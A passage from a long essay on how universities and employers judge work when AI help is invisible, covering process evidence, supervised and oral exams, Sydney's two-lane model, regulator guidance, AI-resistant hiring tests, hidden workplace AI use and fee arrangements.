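Peppet finds that the effect weakens when nobody can tell whether a silent person is hiding something or has no information. Many students never turn tracking on, so a missing record may mean only that. Peppet doubts that a ban on asking would help, because people with favourable records would volunteer them anyway. A ban on using the information fits this case better. A university can forbid panels to draw any conclusion from a missing record while letting accused students submit their records. It can also offer an alternative to tracking, as Mills does in her classes, where students who are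 uncomfortable with it can meet her for an extra conference.

### The cost of reading it all

Process evidence is useful only if somebody reads it. If 200 students each hand in three extra pieces and each piece takes four minutes to mark, the course needs another 40 hours of marking. Durham University expects well-designed stages to spread the marking load, but spreading it does not in itself reduce it. Northeastern University's *Process-Focused Learning* suggests peer feedback, brief check-ins or, in large courses, reading a sample and commenting to the whole class. It also warns that reflections can become box-ticking.

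Grading the process takes up students' time and reduces their privacy, and the burden falls unevenly. An honest student may spend several hours annotating sources and writing up her decisions, while a classmate who has AI write the essay can have it write the documentation too. Heavy documentation can therefore widen the difference in effort that made cheating attractive. Asking for less helps. Mills, for example, sees only the total time, which text the student typed or pasted, and how the student used Grammarly. She leaves out early versions and timestamps.

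### Where process evidence is enough

Process evidence is enough on its own for decisions that do little harm if the evidence is false. A lecturer can use it to give feedback, spot a student who is falling behind or award a few marks for taking part. An accused student can also use it, because the university carries the burden of proof and she only has to raise a serious doubt. Some guilty students will avoid punishment by forging drafts, but under a stricter standard the university would convict some honest students who kept poor records.

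When a large share of a grade is at stake, or when an institution certifies that a student can weigh historical explanations unaided, it needs a check that she cannot prepare for by generating more documents. Her drafts make that check easier to design. If the second draft contains an argument about railway timetables that is missing from the final essay, the lecturer can ask her in person why she dropped it.

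## Short supervised tests of unaided ability

A lecturer who asks a student in person why she dropped an argument is running a small supervised assessment. Larger ones, such as invigilated exams and observed practicals, need staff, rooms and timetables and make many students anxious, so a university has to decide the minimum number it needs.

### Sydney's two lanes

The best-known answer is the University of Sydney's two-lane approach. Every assessment goes into either a secure lane, where staff supervise students in person, or an open lane, where staff don't have to supervise them. *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, the university's staff guide, sets out the rules.

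| | Secure lane | Open lane |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To check what students have learnt | To help students learn |
| AI | The examiner may allow, restrict or forbid it | Nobody may restrict or forbid it |
| Planned for | The whole degree or major | The individual course unit |
| Examples | Written, practical and oral exams, supervised class tasks, observed placements | Essays, out-of-class quizzes, data analysis, dissertations |

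Assessments in the secure lane can allow AI. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* gives the example of an architecture student who uses an image generator in a supervised mock meeting with a client. That is a fair test if the degree aims to teach design with such tools.

In the open lane, a lecturer can only advise students on their use of AI, so there is no room for the middle lane that Curtis wants. The university suggests treating AI as a menu from which students may order anything while the teacher recommends the better dishes. It warns that students who ignore the advice and skip the learning in open work "will fail the assessments of that learning" later.

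Sydney describes secure assessment as expensive, intrusive and inconvenient, and wants it at milestones in a degree. One model is a must-pass task at the end of each year, starting with an oral discussion and ending with a final exam. Supervising one task a year would be far easier than supervising every assessment. Sydney's units averaged 4.4 assessments each in 2024, so a student who takes 24 units completes about 106.

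Three tests cannot cover everything taught in 24 units, but Sydney argues that Australian law emphasises the outcomes of a whole course of study, so the tests need to sample what a graduate should be able to do. A history student might write open essays on a dozen periods and then, in a supervised room, weigh two explanations of an event she has never studied.

The University of Sydney has changed its rules faster than its teaching. A new integrity policy removed lecturers' power to ban AI in open work. The university planned to have the secure and open categories in its course database for the second semester of 2025 and scheduled the units for early 2026. Each degree programme must then work out which of its outcomes the secure tests cover and redesign the tests that fall short. This is the hard part, and it comes last on the university's timeline, which runs from 2023 to 2026.

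The University of Sydney counts an assessment as "secure" only if it is supervised in person, so remote proctoring does not qualify. According to the university's *Navigating AI in Higher Education*, all its online programmes are likely to need in-person assessment by 2027, perhaps at exam centres, at partner institutions or during short residential courses.

### What the Australian regulator asks for

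Australia's university regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), sets out two principles in its 2023 guidance, *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence*. Assessment should prepare students to take part ethically and actively in a society full of AI, and trustworthy judgements about learning need "multiple, inclusive, and contextualised approaches to assessment". Sydney bases its open lane on the first principle and its secure lane on the second. The guidance does not prescribe exams, and its call for multiple approaches is a reason not to base a degree on a single exam.

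In September 2025 TEQSA published a follow-up, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*. It says universities can reform assessment across a whole programme, secure some assessment in every unit, or combine the two. Both documents are guidance, so universities can choose their own method, but under the Higher Education Standards Framework they are legally required to show that their graduates have achieved the outcomes of their course.

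Other universities are now writing similar duties into their rules. The *Assessment and Progression Policy Information Sheet* requires programmes at the University of New South Wales to assure their outcomes with secure assessment from January 2027, and to plan assessment across the whole programme from January 2028. Because planning across a programme keeps the number of secure tests small, this order may lead departments to add tests in 2027 that they drop a year later.

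### Averages and hurdles

A supervised test protects a degree only if failing it has consequences. Suppose a student scores 85 on open work, which counts for 60% of her mark, and 30 on a supervised test, which counts for 40%:

0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 30 = 51 + 12 = 63

The student passes comfortably, although she clearly failed the only test of her unaided ability. Australian universities usually set the pass mark at 50, so her 51 points from open work would have been enough even if she had handed in a blank test paper.

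Giving the test more weight helps less than one might expect.

| Weight of the supervised test | Her overall mark |
|---|---|
| 20% | 74 |
| 40% | 63 |
| 60% | 52 |
| 80% | 41 |

With a pass mark of 50, she fails only if the test counts for more than about 64% of her mark. Sydney allows no single exam or in-semester test to count for more than 60%. With the British pass mark of 40, the test would have to count for more than about 82%.

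A "hurdle", a test that students must pass whatever their other marks, would stop this student even if it were worth only 10% of the mark. It guarantees a minimum level of unaided ability, but the overall mark still does not measure that ability. With the 60/40 weighting, a student with 85 on open work and 55 on the test finishes on 73, ahead of a classmate with 65 and 75, who finishes on 69. An employer who reads the marks as a ranking of what the two can do alone will get the order wrong.

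Some disciplines at Sydney are considering grading only secure tests and marking open work pass or fail. The university also suggests weighting tasks by the effort they demand, which would give open work the larger share of the final mark. The two ideas conflict because grades on open work motivate students to do it well, as Sydney points out, but also make the final mark harder to interpret. A transcript that reports the two results separately would avoid this conflict.

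Hurdles also fail some people they should pass. Suppose that 10% of capable students fail any one sitting because of illness, nerves or an unlucky paper, and that 5% of students who lack the ability pass. If everyone who fails gets a second attempt, and the two results are independent, only 1% of capable students fail both times, but almost 10% of the others now pass. A university has to choose between these errors. A second attempt in the same format also does little for a student who panics in every exam. Sydney recommends practice and adjustments as well as repeat attempts.

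### When a take-home exam becomes supervised

Brattli and colleagues studied 1,066 students in a natural experiment, in which researchers observe a change they did not arrange. Failure rates ranged from 2.1% to 5.7% when students took the exam at home, and rose to 18.4% when the exam became supervised.

Institutions cannot use the jump in failures to count the students who had passed the home exam by using AI but could not do the work, because the jump has other possible causes. Students' ability varies from year to year. Some students would have done worse in a hall even if chatbots had never existed, because a home exam lets them consult notes, textbooks and friends. Students who expect one format may also prepare badly for another.

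It matters more for validity. If the course claims that students can solve its problems unaided, the supervised result is a better estimate of how many can, whether the others had relied on a chatbot or a textbook. If the failure rate fell in later supervised years, that would suggest that some students had needed to get used to the format, or that they studied harder once they knew what to expect. Harder studying would be an excellent result for the university.

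### A conversational exam

A supervised exam can be a conversation. *The Conversational Exam* (Barba and Stegner, 2026) describes an exam for an engineering computing course at George Washington University. Barba had earlier welcomed AI into the course and saw attendance and learning fall as students pasted homework questions into chatbots.

The 58 students each booked one of ten half-hour sessions over two days. In each session, five or six students sat around a table with their laptops. Each drew a question from a paper bag, read it aloud and had two minutes to write the code while explaining it. One question was to generate ten equally spaced numbers from zero to pi and find the magnitude of the resulting list. In a second round, students had three minutes for a harder question.

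For every question, the staff had prepared a hint, an easier version for students who got stuck, and a harder follow-up for those who finished quickly, such as what would change if a matrix were not symmetric. One instructor asked the questions, another marked the answers on a prepared sheet, and a teaching assistant kept time and chose which laptop to project.

Students could use AI to explain an error message but not to write code. Students kept to this limit because every student shared a screen in the room and an instructor could see if anyone opened a chatbot. The observation was open, short and announced beforehand, so it does not count as surveillance.

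Ten half-hour sessions with three staff take 15 staff hours, or about 16 minutes per student. At the same rate, a lecture course with 300 students would need 52 sessions and 78 staff hours. Marking 300 essays at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, so the exam could save time if it replaced an essay but would otherwise add a heavy load. The exam hours don't include preparing 60 questions and their marking sheets, which Barba and Stegner call laborious, though they can reuse much of that work.

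The average mark was around 80 on each of two such exams. A student with the lowest rating on everything would get 25, and one rated "proficient" on everything would get 75, so the average was slightly better than proficient. Barba and Stegner thought it was quite clear which students had engaged with the course. This is the judgement of two experienced teachers, who report no comparison with another test and no check on whether a second marker would have agreed.

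A few students who answered badly called the random questions unfair, and they have a point. A student who can answer 70% of the questions in each bag has a 49% chance of drawing two she can answer, a 42% chance of drawing one and a 9% chance of drawing none. The hints and easier versions reduce the effect of luck, but two questions are a small sample of a term's work. The exam is sound as one of several results, but it would need more questions if students had to pass it to pass the course.

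Extra time for disabled students caused the most trouble. At first the staff used the same timer for everyone and discreetly watched students with extra time for another minute or two, so that classmates wouldn't learn who had accommodations. One student complained and wanted the extra time given openly. For the second exam, the staff had to get each student with extra time to agree to a visibly different timer, which took several calls with the disability office.

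### Oral exams run by AI

AI can also conduct oral exams. In late 2025, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos of New York University had a voice agent examine 36 students for about 25 minutes each, and several language models then graded the transcripts. The computing cost about $15, or 42 cents a student. Two human examiners would have needed 30 hours between them. Most students agreed that the exam tested what they understood, but 83% found it more stressful than a written one.

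The price makes frequent practice orals feasible even in a very large course, but an oral that students must pass also has to be secure. A student who talks to a voice agent at home can have a second chatbot listening to the questions and suggesting answers on another screen, and filming her to prevent this would be a return to remote proctoring. The test would need a supervised room, perhaps with one invigilator for a dozen booths, and the room would cost far more than the AI. Universities would also have to check the marks, since a student who fails will want a person to explain why.

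### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 11 November 2026, the Office for Students, England's university regulator, and Advance HE, a charity that works to improve university teaching, published *Making AI work for students* (2026), having talked to students and staff from June to September. According to the report, students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge being assessed. It judges that secure approaches "will often be the most effective", and that tasks that build in AI will often be positive but need careful design.

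The evidence comes from interviews. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that interviewees described classmates who used a language model to finish assessed work in minutes and earned marks comparable to those of students who worked unaided. These accounts are believable, but they do not show how often this happens.

The Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) explains that the regulator also issued guidance because participants had asked how its conditions of registration apply to AI. Josh Fleming, the regulator's director of strategy, called for "far greater use of AI-free assessment". The regulator can fine a university that fails to meet the conditions or suspend its access to student support funding.

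Fleming was more cautious in *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), which warns that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. The article commends the University of Bath, whose own two-lane model requires an assessment either to take place in a closed, AI-free setting or to assume that students will use AI.

Their list of formats that keep AI out includes presentations, which is too generous. A student can have a chatbot write the script and slides, then rehearse them and deliver them well. Sydney classes a presentation as open work and only the live questions afterwards as secure. An English university that replaces its essays with presentations but leaves out the questions will gain little.

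Others wanted the regulator to go further. Policy Exchange, a London think tank, called for an end to remote unsupervised exams. The case against these exams is easy to make, because they put students under time pressure but are no more secure than a take-home essay. A university could keep them as open practice, but should not use them to certify anything. HEPI's *Verifiable judgment* proposes that the regulator make a university's policy on AI and assessment an auditable condition of registration. It favours oral exams, supervised problem-solving, project work and portfolios, though the last two would still need some supervised check.

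Much of the opposition was to a return to the exam hall. The Guardian had summarised the advice as a call for "traditional exams and in-person presentations". Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, replies that the report uses the word "traditional" only once, in a passing reference to the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments. Rust supports the regulator's wider aim but fears that some academics will treat the headline as permission to scrap coursework.

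### Objections and replies

Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, told Times Higher Education in *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026) that pushing for a return to in-person assessment would be the worst response to AI. She worries that such tests measure students' skills poorly. A two-hour exam cannot show whether a student can develop an argument from a month of archival research.

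The two-lane reply is to keep the archive project as open work and use a short supervised test to supply the missing evidence about the student. The history lecturer could let students write the essay with any tools and then question each of them about it for ten minutes, which takes 20 hours for a class of 120. This meets most of the objection. The conversation shows that a student understands her argument, but only watching her for a month would show that she could have built it alone in that time. A university that excludes surveillance has to stop certifying that ability, or certify the essay only as work done with available tools.

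Universities most readily object to the workload. In *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, McVitty (2026) accepts that universities are responsible for their standards but points out that most are redesigning assessment with little money to invest and considerable internal resistance. She thinks they need to know how to make changes much more than which changes to make.

The comparison between the conversational exam and essay marking suggests that supervision can replace staff work as well as add to it. A department will overwhelm its staff if it adds supervised tests and keeps every essay, quiz and presentation, but it can free marking time for orals by making much of its open work pass or fail. Somebody has to fund that redesign before it saves any time.

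Anxiety is a more serious problem because it can distort the result. Barba and Stegner began each session with an easy task that everyone did together, encouraged students throughout, and let them watch classmates go first. But some students would find an audience of classmates worse than one examiner. Practice in the same format should help most people, and a choice between a written and an oral test would help others.

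For some students, good manners and practice are not enough. Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol with social anxiety disorder, took her own life in 2018 on the day of an assessed presentation. In 2022 a court found that the university had discriminated against her by failing to make reasonable adjustments to its oral assessments, and the High Court upheld that finding in 2024. The courts distinguished between the ability a university must test and the method it uses to test it. Explaining an experiment is part of physics, but an oral interview was only one of several ways to test that ability.

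The same distinction applies to students who stammer. A timed oral, such as the two-minute questions in the conversational exam, would partly measure their fluency. An examiner can remove the time limit, or let the student type answers in the same room and put follow-up questions in writing. Either change keeps the test secure, because its security comes from the examiner's presence and the unpredictable questions. Where speech is itself the skill being tested, as in a language degree, the examiner can still give more time and not count stammering as an error.

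Students who work in a second language lose a useful aid when a test bars AI. The Office for Students notes that AI may particularly benefit them, along with disabled students. Second-language students write more slowly in a supervised essay, and in an oral they have to follow fast speech. An oral examiner can, however, rephrase a question or ask what a clumsy sentence meant, which an essay marker cannot do. A university has no reason to test English incidentally in a degree that does not claim to certify it. In the secure lane, examiners decide which tools to permit, so they can allow a dictionary or an approved translation tool.

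These adjustments take time, and they are easier for a lecturer with 20 students than for one with 300. Every other system is unfair too, but making these adjustments is a stronger reply than pointing that out.

### Glasses, rings and earpieces

The security of supervised tests has always been a matter of degree, and wearable devices are reducing it. Smart glasses can photograph a question and show the wearer an answer, and an earpiece can read an answer aloud. Sydney's framework therefore requires supervisors to be able to restrict glasses, rings and earpieces, and the university expects securing assessments to take more work.

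School exams face the same problem. On 18 November 2026, Sir Ian Bauckham, head of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, wrote to the organisations that award qualifications. His *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) tells them to train school staff, in time for the summer 2027 exams, to spot the misuse of wearables, but adds that "we cannot rely on invigilators alone". It also says that Ofqual will soon propose changes to non-exam assessment in A-level history and English, because it has become difficult to establish whether unsupervised extended writing is a student's own. Schools may therefore move work under supervision while supervision is becoming less reliable.

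The two-lane approach raises the stakes of supervised tests. If one test a year decides whether a student continues, hidden help in that test benefits her far more than five extra marks on an essay would, so deterring her requires a much better chance of catching her. Spreading the decision over several tests in different formats lowers the reward for cheating in any one of them.

Devices also help more in some test formats than in others. Smart glasses are very useful in a written test of standard questions. An oral exam is harder to cheat in because a student with an earpiece has to listen to the examiner and the device at the same time, then answer follow-up questions about what they just said. This difficulty will shrink as devices get faster. Practical tests hold up better because an earpiece can tell a student the next step of an injection but can't help them keep their hand steady.

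Stricter checks soon become intrusive. Examiners can take phones and inspect glasses at the door quickly and openly, and students can know about it in advance. Searching students' bodies for earpieces is much harder to defend. Some students also need hearing aids, and Sydney notes that manufacturers are putting AI into them. An examiner cannot simply ask a deaf student to take hers out, but the university could offer her a written test or lend her a simpler aid for the hour.

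### If all observation is excluded

If an institution interprets its refusal of surveillance strictly enough to rule out even an invigilator, it cannot run secure tests. It can still set open tasks, give feedback and grade the quality of the work it receives. It can honestly report that grade as the standard of work a student produced with the tools available to her, but it cannot certify that she can do anything unaided.

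An institution could leave certification to another organisation, such as a professional body that runs its own exams. A law graduate might earn a degree without supervised assessment and then sit a supervised qualifying exam. This suits subjects that lead to a licensed profession, but it still relies on observation by another organisation, and history graduates have no comparable exam.

Optional orals would not stay optional for long either, for the same reason that voluntary writing records do not. An institution that holds to the strict reading therefore has to accept that its degree certifies less, and employers who want to know what its graduates can do alone will have to test them.

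## Hiring and judging work when AI help is invisible

Employers who run their own tests of applicants face the same problem as universities, and they face it again after they hire someone. But an employer may need to know about AI use for four reasons, each requiring different information.

| Purpose | What the employer needs to find out | Does it help to know that someone used AI? |
|---|---|---|
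| Inferring skill | Whether this person can do the job with the tools the job allows | Yes, because AI help can hide a lack of skill |
| Protecting confidential data | Which tool received which data | Partly, since a report can be free of AI text although its author pasted client files into a chatbot |
| Setting pay or billing hours | What the contract pays for, and whether the worker delivered it | Only if pay depends on hours |
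| Judging reliability | Whether the facts and figures are right | A little, because it suggests what to check first |

### Why a good cover letter used to be informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn about ability they cannot see. An applicant sends a signal, such as a qualification or a careful letter, which is informative only if less able people find it harder to produce.

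Suppose a strong applicant, who knows the work, can tailor a letter to the job in one hour, while a weak applicant needs four. Each is willing to spend up to two hours for a better chance of an interview. The strong applicant writes the tailored letter, the weak applicant sends a standard one, and the employer can tell them apart before meeting them.

If a chatbot can write a cover letter in five minutes for strong and weak applicants alike, both will send one, and the employer learns nothing from it about their ability. A longer application doesn't help the employer judge ability either if it adds the same work for everyone. A form that takes every applicant ninety minutes shows who wants the job enough to fill it in, which is worth something, but not who would be good at it.

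*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this idea on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. All the jobs had a fixed price and a budget between $30 and $250.

A language model scored proposals on nine questions, such as whether the freelancer had read the job details and understood the job's purpose. Scores for tailoring counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. The website's click records showed how long each freelancer took to apply after opening the job post, which served as a measure of effort.

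Before the release of ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better than another raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to favor better proposals, because freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one, and those who had made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

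By spring 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer to write were now less tailored, and a good proposal no longer predicted a good result. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29.

Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals to estimate the damage if they became worthless. Freelancers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, those in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Employers lost almost nothing because they paid less for weaker workers, so freelancers bore most of the loss. These are simulated results for a market with no signalling at all, and the $15 shows that the real market still had some. A company filling a permanent post can also use references and interviews.

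The study gives little support for relying on track record instead. The information employers could see about a freelancer, including reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability. An employer with 200 well-written letters might do as well to check which applicants meet the basic requirements and pick interviewees from them at random.

### One take-home test and three redesigns

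Employers often used take-home tests because they were harder to fake than letters. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published by the AI company Anthropic, describes one the company gave to performance engineers, who make software run faster on specialised chips. Candidates had four hours to speed up a slow program for an imaginary chip, and they could use AI, as they would at work.

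The test worked well at first. More than 1,000 people took it, and it helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers. Several of the best hires came straight from an undergraduate degree and had little on their CVs to recommend them.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude, Anthropic's own model. A new version, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost every human result within the time limit. Hume designed a second test that started at the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle. He also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because the longer test was delaying hiring.

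The second test remained useful for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, and after two hours it matched the best human score, which came from a candidate who relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume rejected this partly because Anthropic could not easily enforce a ban, and partly because he wanted people to show what they could add when they had AI, as they do on the job. Others suggested passing only candidates who clearly beat what Claude could do alone. But people spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, so a candidate's best strategy might have been to let Claude do the work and watch.

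Hume next built a harder problem from real work he had done at Anthropic. Claude solved that too when it had more time to think, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. He finally chose puzzles in a tiny, deliberately awkward programming language, unlike anything in normal engineering, and Claude failed the first one he tried. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work. But the test no longer resembles the job, and Hume concludes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

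The final test relies on friction, so it will work only as long as models find such puzzles difficult, and newer models have appeared since Hume wrote. Anthropic can try its tests on models before releasing them, whereas other employers learn that a new model can solve their test after their applicants do. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* calls this a "treadmill". Elicit, which makes an AI research tool, wrote a new take-home test, and Opus 4.5 solved it more or less on the first attempt.

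### Interviews in person and interviews with AI

Many employers have gone back to watching candidates work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews to check that candidates knew the fundamentals. In remote interviews, Elicit has met candidates who used AI to answer screening questions as the interviewer asked them, and others who used AI filters to change their appearance on video.

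An in-person interview is not surveillance, because it is brief and open and the candidate agrees to it in advance. It can show what someone understands, but it is a narrow sample of their work. Hume notes that a 50-minute interview gives a candidate little time to understand an existing system or build a tool to examine it, and both are a large part of the job. Travel also costs money and excludes some people, so an employer could pay the fare or offer a supervised room closer to the candidate's home.

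Other employers have made AI part of the interview. In June 2025 Canva, an Australian design software company, said it expected candidates for many engineering jobs to use AI tools in coding interviews, where interviewers can watch how they guide the tool and what they reject. Elicit considers reviewing AI-written code an increasingly important skill and notices when it is missing.

Employers can also pair an open task with questions in person, as universities do. They can set a realistic take-home test and then spend twenty minutes asking the candidate about it, so the test no longer has to be too hard for the newest AI model. This takes more of the employer's time. The old take-home could sort hundreds of applicants before anyone met them, but twenty-minute conversations with 300 people take 100 hours.

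### How much AI use employers don't see

Hidden AI use is common once people are in the job, though estimates vary widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten of 25,000 British workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of British employees have used unapproved tools.

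Most of the gap probably comes from the wording of the question. A tool is "unapproved" if nobody has considered it, and many employers have considered few tools. The typical hidden user in Britain has broken no rule. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that 71% of those who use AI at work use tools that their employer neither requires nor prohibits, and that 11% use tools their employer would frown on or has banned.

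An American survey is harder to reconcile with this. According to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, 66% of office workers surveyed by PagerDuty, a software company, said they had used AI at work even though they thought it was not allowed. The figure was 72% in organisations with at least 1,500 people and 60% in smaller ones. Many of these surveys come from companies that sell software for managing AI or staff and gain from alarming results.

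Employees also give varied reasons for keeping quiet:

- **Embarrassment.** Smith (2026) reports a survey by Employment Hero, a payroll company, in which 42% of employees felt they were cheating when they used AI at work. In BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*, the youngest workers feared that others would judge them.
- **Indifference.** Older workers in the same survey mostly saw no need to mention it.
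- **Advantage.** EMARKETER's *AI at work* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti in which 36% of those who hid their AI use liked having a "secret advantage".
- **Fear for their jobs.** In Deloitte's survey, 63% worried that their manager might think AI could do their work. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, cites an April 2026 survey of American employees who were anxious about layoffs. Almost 63% had never told their manager that AI was doing the work, and the figure was 74% where layoffs had already happened.

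Colleagues penalize people who admit to using AI, which explains why employees are embarrassed to admit it but not why they fear losing their jobs. An employee whose colleagues admire AI use may still hide how much of her job AI can do, for fear of being replaced.

### Why bans drive AI use out of sight

The best reason for an employer to control AI use is to protect confidential data. James Longster, a British lawyer quoted in Claims Journal, says unauthorised tools are nearly always consumer versions that will train on what employees enter. The data-security company Cyberhaven found sensitive data in almost 40% of the AI interactions it tracked. For this purpose, an employer needs to know where its data went, not whether the employee used the chatbot's answer.

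Banning AI changes where people use it more than whether they use it. An analyst who cannot open a chatbot on her office computer can photograph a client's spreadsheet with her phone and upload it. The data then goes to a consumer account, and the employer is less likely to find out. The ban does stop cautious employees, but they were the least likely to leak anything.

Limited evidence suggests that workplace bans may not stop AI use. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, found little difference in use between employers with different kinds of policy, and expects staff to get round a ban by switching to another tool. Thomson Reuters warns government agencies that outright bans tend to push AI use further out of view. Gloucestershire Police did catch and dismiss an employee who had used personal accounts to get round blocked websites. But the employment lawyer Ailie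 Murray told Bloomberg (reprinted in Claims Journal) that employers may have no evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones.

Many employers who want to discipline workers for hidden AI use have not explained the rules. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the software company WalkMe in which 78% of executives wanted such discipline, but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved.

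Bans on AI are especially hard on people who use it to work around a disability. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. Eight worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and five of those eight said they used it anyway. Three participants described using it on a personal laptop rather than a company machine.

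The participants had strong reasons to use AI. A sighted programmer can spot an error at a glance, but one participant had to check as many as 1,000 lines character by character with a screen reader, which could take a whole day. Using ChatGPT, he found that a bracket was missing on line 998. Others used AI to describe diagrams and screenshots that colleagues sent, so they didn't have to keep asking for help. A more senior participant had "turned a blind eye" when colleagues used AI responsibly and their work seemed better for it.

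An employer could exempt such employees from the ban, and Cha and colleagues recommend treating AI as a possible accommodation. But an exemption helps only those who ask for it, and asking may mean revealing a disability. One participant had lost contracts many times after clients learned that he was blind. If everyone could use a safe tool, workers like him would not have to explain why they need it. The tool must also be accessible to them. One company had built its own version of ChatGPT, which a blind employee found inaccessible.

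### Approved tools and amnesties

Providing an approved tool moves people away from personal accounts. Netskope, a security company that tracks its customers' internet traffic, found that the share of workplace AI users on personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47% in a year. In the company's European figures, reported in Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*, personal use fell from 79% to 43% while the share using employer-managed accounts rose from 28% to 72%.

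The last two European figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of users have both kinds of account. The true share is probably much higher, because such tracking is likely to miss employees' own phones. Dynamic Business quotes research by the consultancy Gartner in which 88% of employees with access to a company AI tool also used personal ones for work, often to save time. People who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report large time savings as those who used only the company's tool. An approved tool will not keep data inside the company if it is noticeably worse than the free one on an employee's phone.

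Some public bodies now advise something close to an amnesty for hidden AI use. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* advises employers to make it safe for staff to admit their current AI use, to name the acceptable tools, and to treat hidden use as a sign of unmet need. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects hidden use to persist because staff adopt new services faster than employers can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

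This advice is sensible, but it comes with no reported results, and little evidence has been published on what amnesties achieve. An amnesty can remove the fear of discipline, and an employer that learns which files staff have uploaded can warn the clients concerned. But a promise not to punish staff does little for those who fear they will be replaced if they admit using AI.

### Two hours' work at a ten-hour price

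In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström analysed an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works. Pay then has to depend on the result, or on other evidence of effort that both sides can observe. Later theorists added that a contract can be enforced only on facts that the parties could prove to a court. AI has made hours worked much weaker evidence of effort.

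Suppose a freelance analyst charges $100 an hour for market reports that usually take ten hours. With AI she now finishes one in two hours, and the client cannot tell.

| Arrangement | Client pays | She earns per hour worked | What the client has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, billed honestly | $200 | $100 | Her hours |
| Hourly, billed as ten hours | $1,000 | $500 | Her hours |
| Fixed fee at the old price | $1,000 | $500 | The report |
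| Fixed fee after negotiation | $500 | $250 | The report |

Under an hourly contract, she loses $800 if she reports her hours honestly. The client could check them only by installing monitoring software, which is surveillance and would still miss work done on another device. Under the fixed fee, she can earn the same $1,000 without a false invoice, and the client doesn't need to know how long she took. Any fixed fee between $200 and $1,000 pays her at least her usual rate and costs the client no more than before. Where the fee settles in that range depends on competition. On Freelancer.com, fixed-price jobs were already 2.7 times as common as hourly ones between 2021 and 2024.

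A fixed fee can also discourage her from correcting errors. If the chatbot gets the competitors' prices wrong and she needs another six hours to repair the report, she earns only about $63 an hour from a $500 fee, so she has a reason to skip the repair if the client won't notice the error. An hourly contract would have paid her for the time spent checking. Fixed fees work best when the client can judge the report on delivery.

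The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, says that lawyers who bill by the hour must bill for the time they actually spend. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to instruct an AI tool may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the draft would once have taken. The opinion adds that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. It also requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a tool that learns from what users enter, and says that a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.

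In Opinion 1901, the Virginia State Bar's ethics committee disagreed with the American Bar Association's advice on flat fees. It reasoned that time is only one of several things that make a fee reasonable, and that the client still receives the same contract or will. Virginia has the better economic argument where clients can compare prices and judge the result. The American Bar Association's caution makes more sense for someone who hires a lawyer once in her life and can do neither. The association's opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own rules.

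A salaried employee who discloses that AI saves her time may not get to keep that time. Suppose she writes four reports in a 40-hour week and AI cuts each to two hours. She has 32 spare hours if she says nothing, but if she tells her manager, the manager can ask for 20 reports at the same salary. Economists call this a ratchet effect, and it gives the "secret advantage" in the Ivanti survey a solid basis. A manager can weaken the effect by promising to leave targets alone for a year, or by sharing the gain as a bonus or time off. Employees have to believe the promise, which is difficult in a company that has just laid people off.

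### Where judging the output fails

An employer can judge much ordinary office work by its result and ignore AI use, as long as someone can see the quality in time. A manager can check a table of competitors' prices before it goes to the client. But a badly drafted clause in a supply contract may look fine until a dispute five years later, and a security flaw in a program may stay hidden until someone exploits it. By then the employer has paid for the work, and the person who did it may have left. Until someone finds such errors, the employer cannot take them into account when deciding on pay or promotion.

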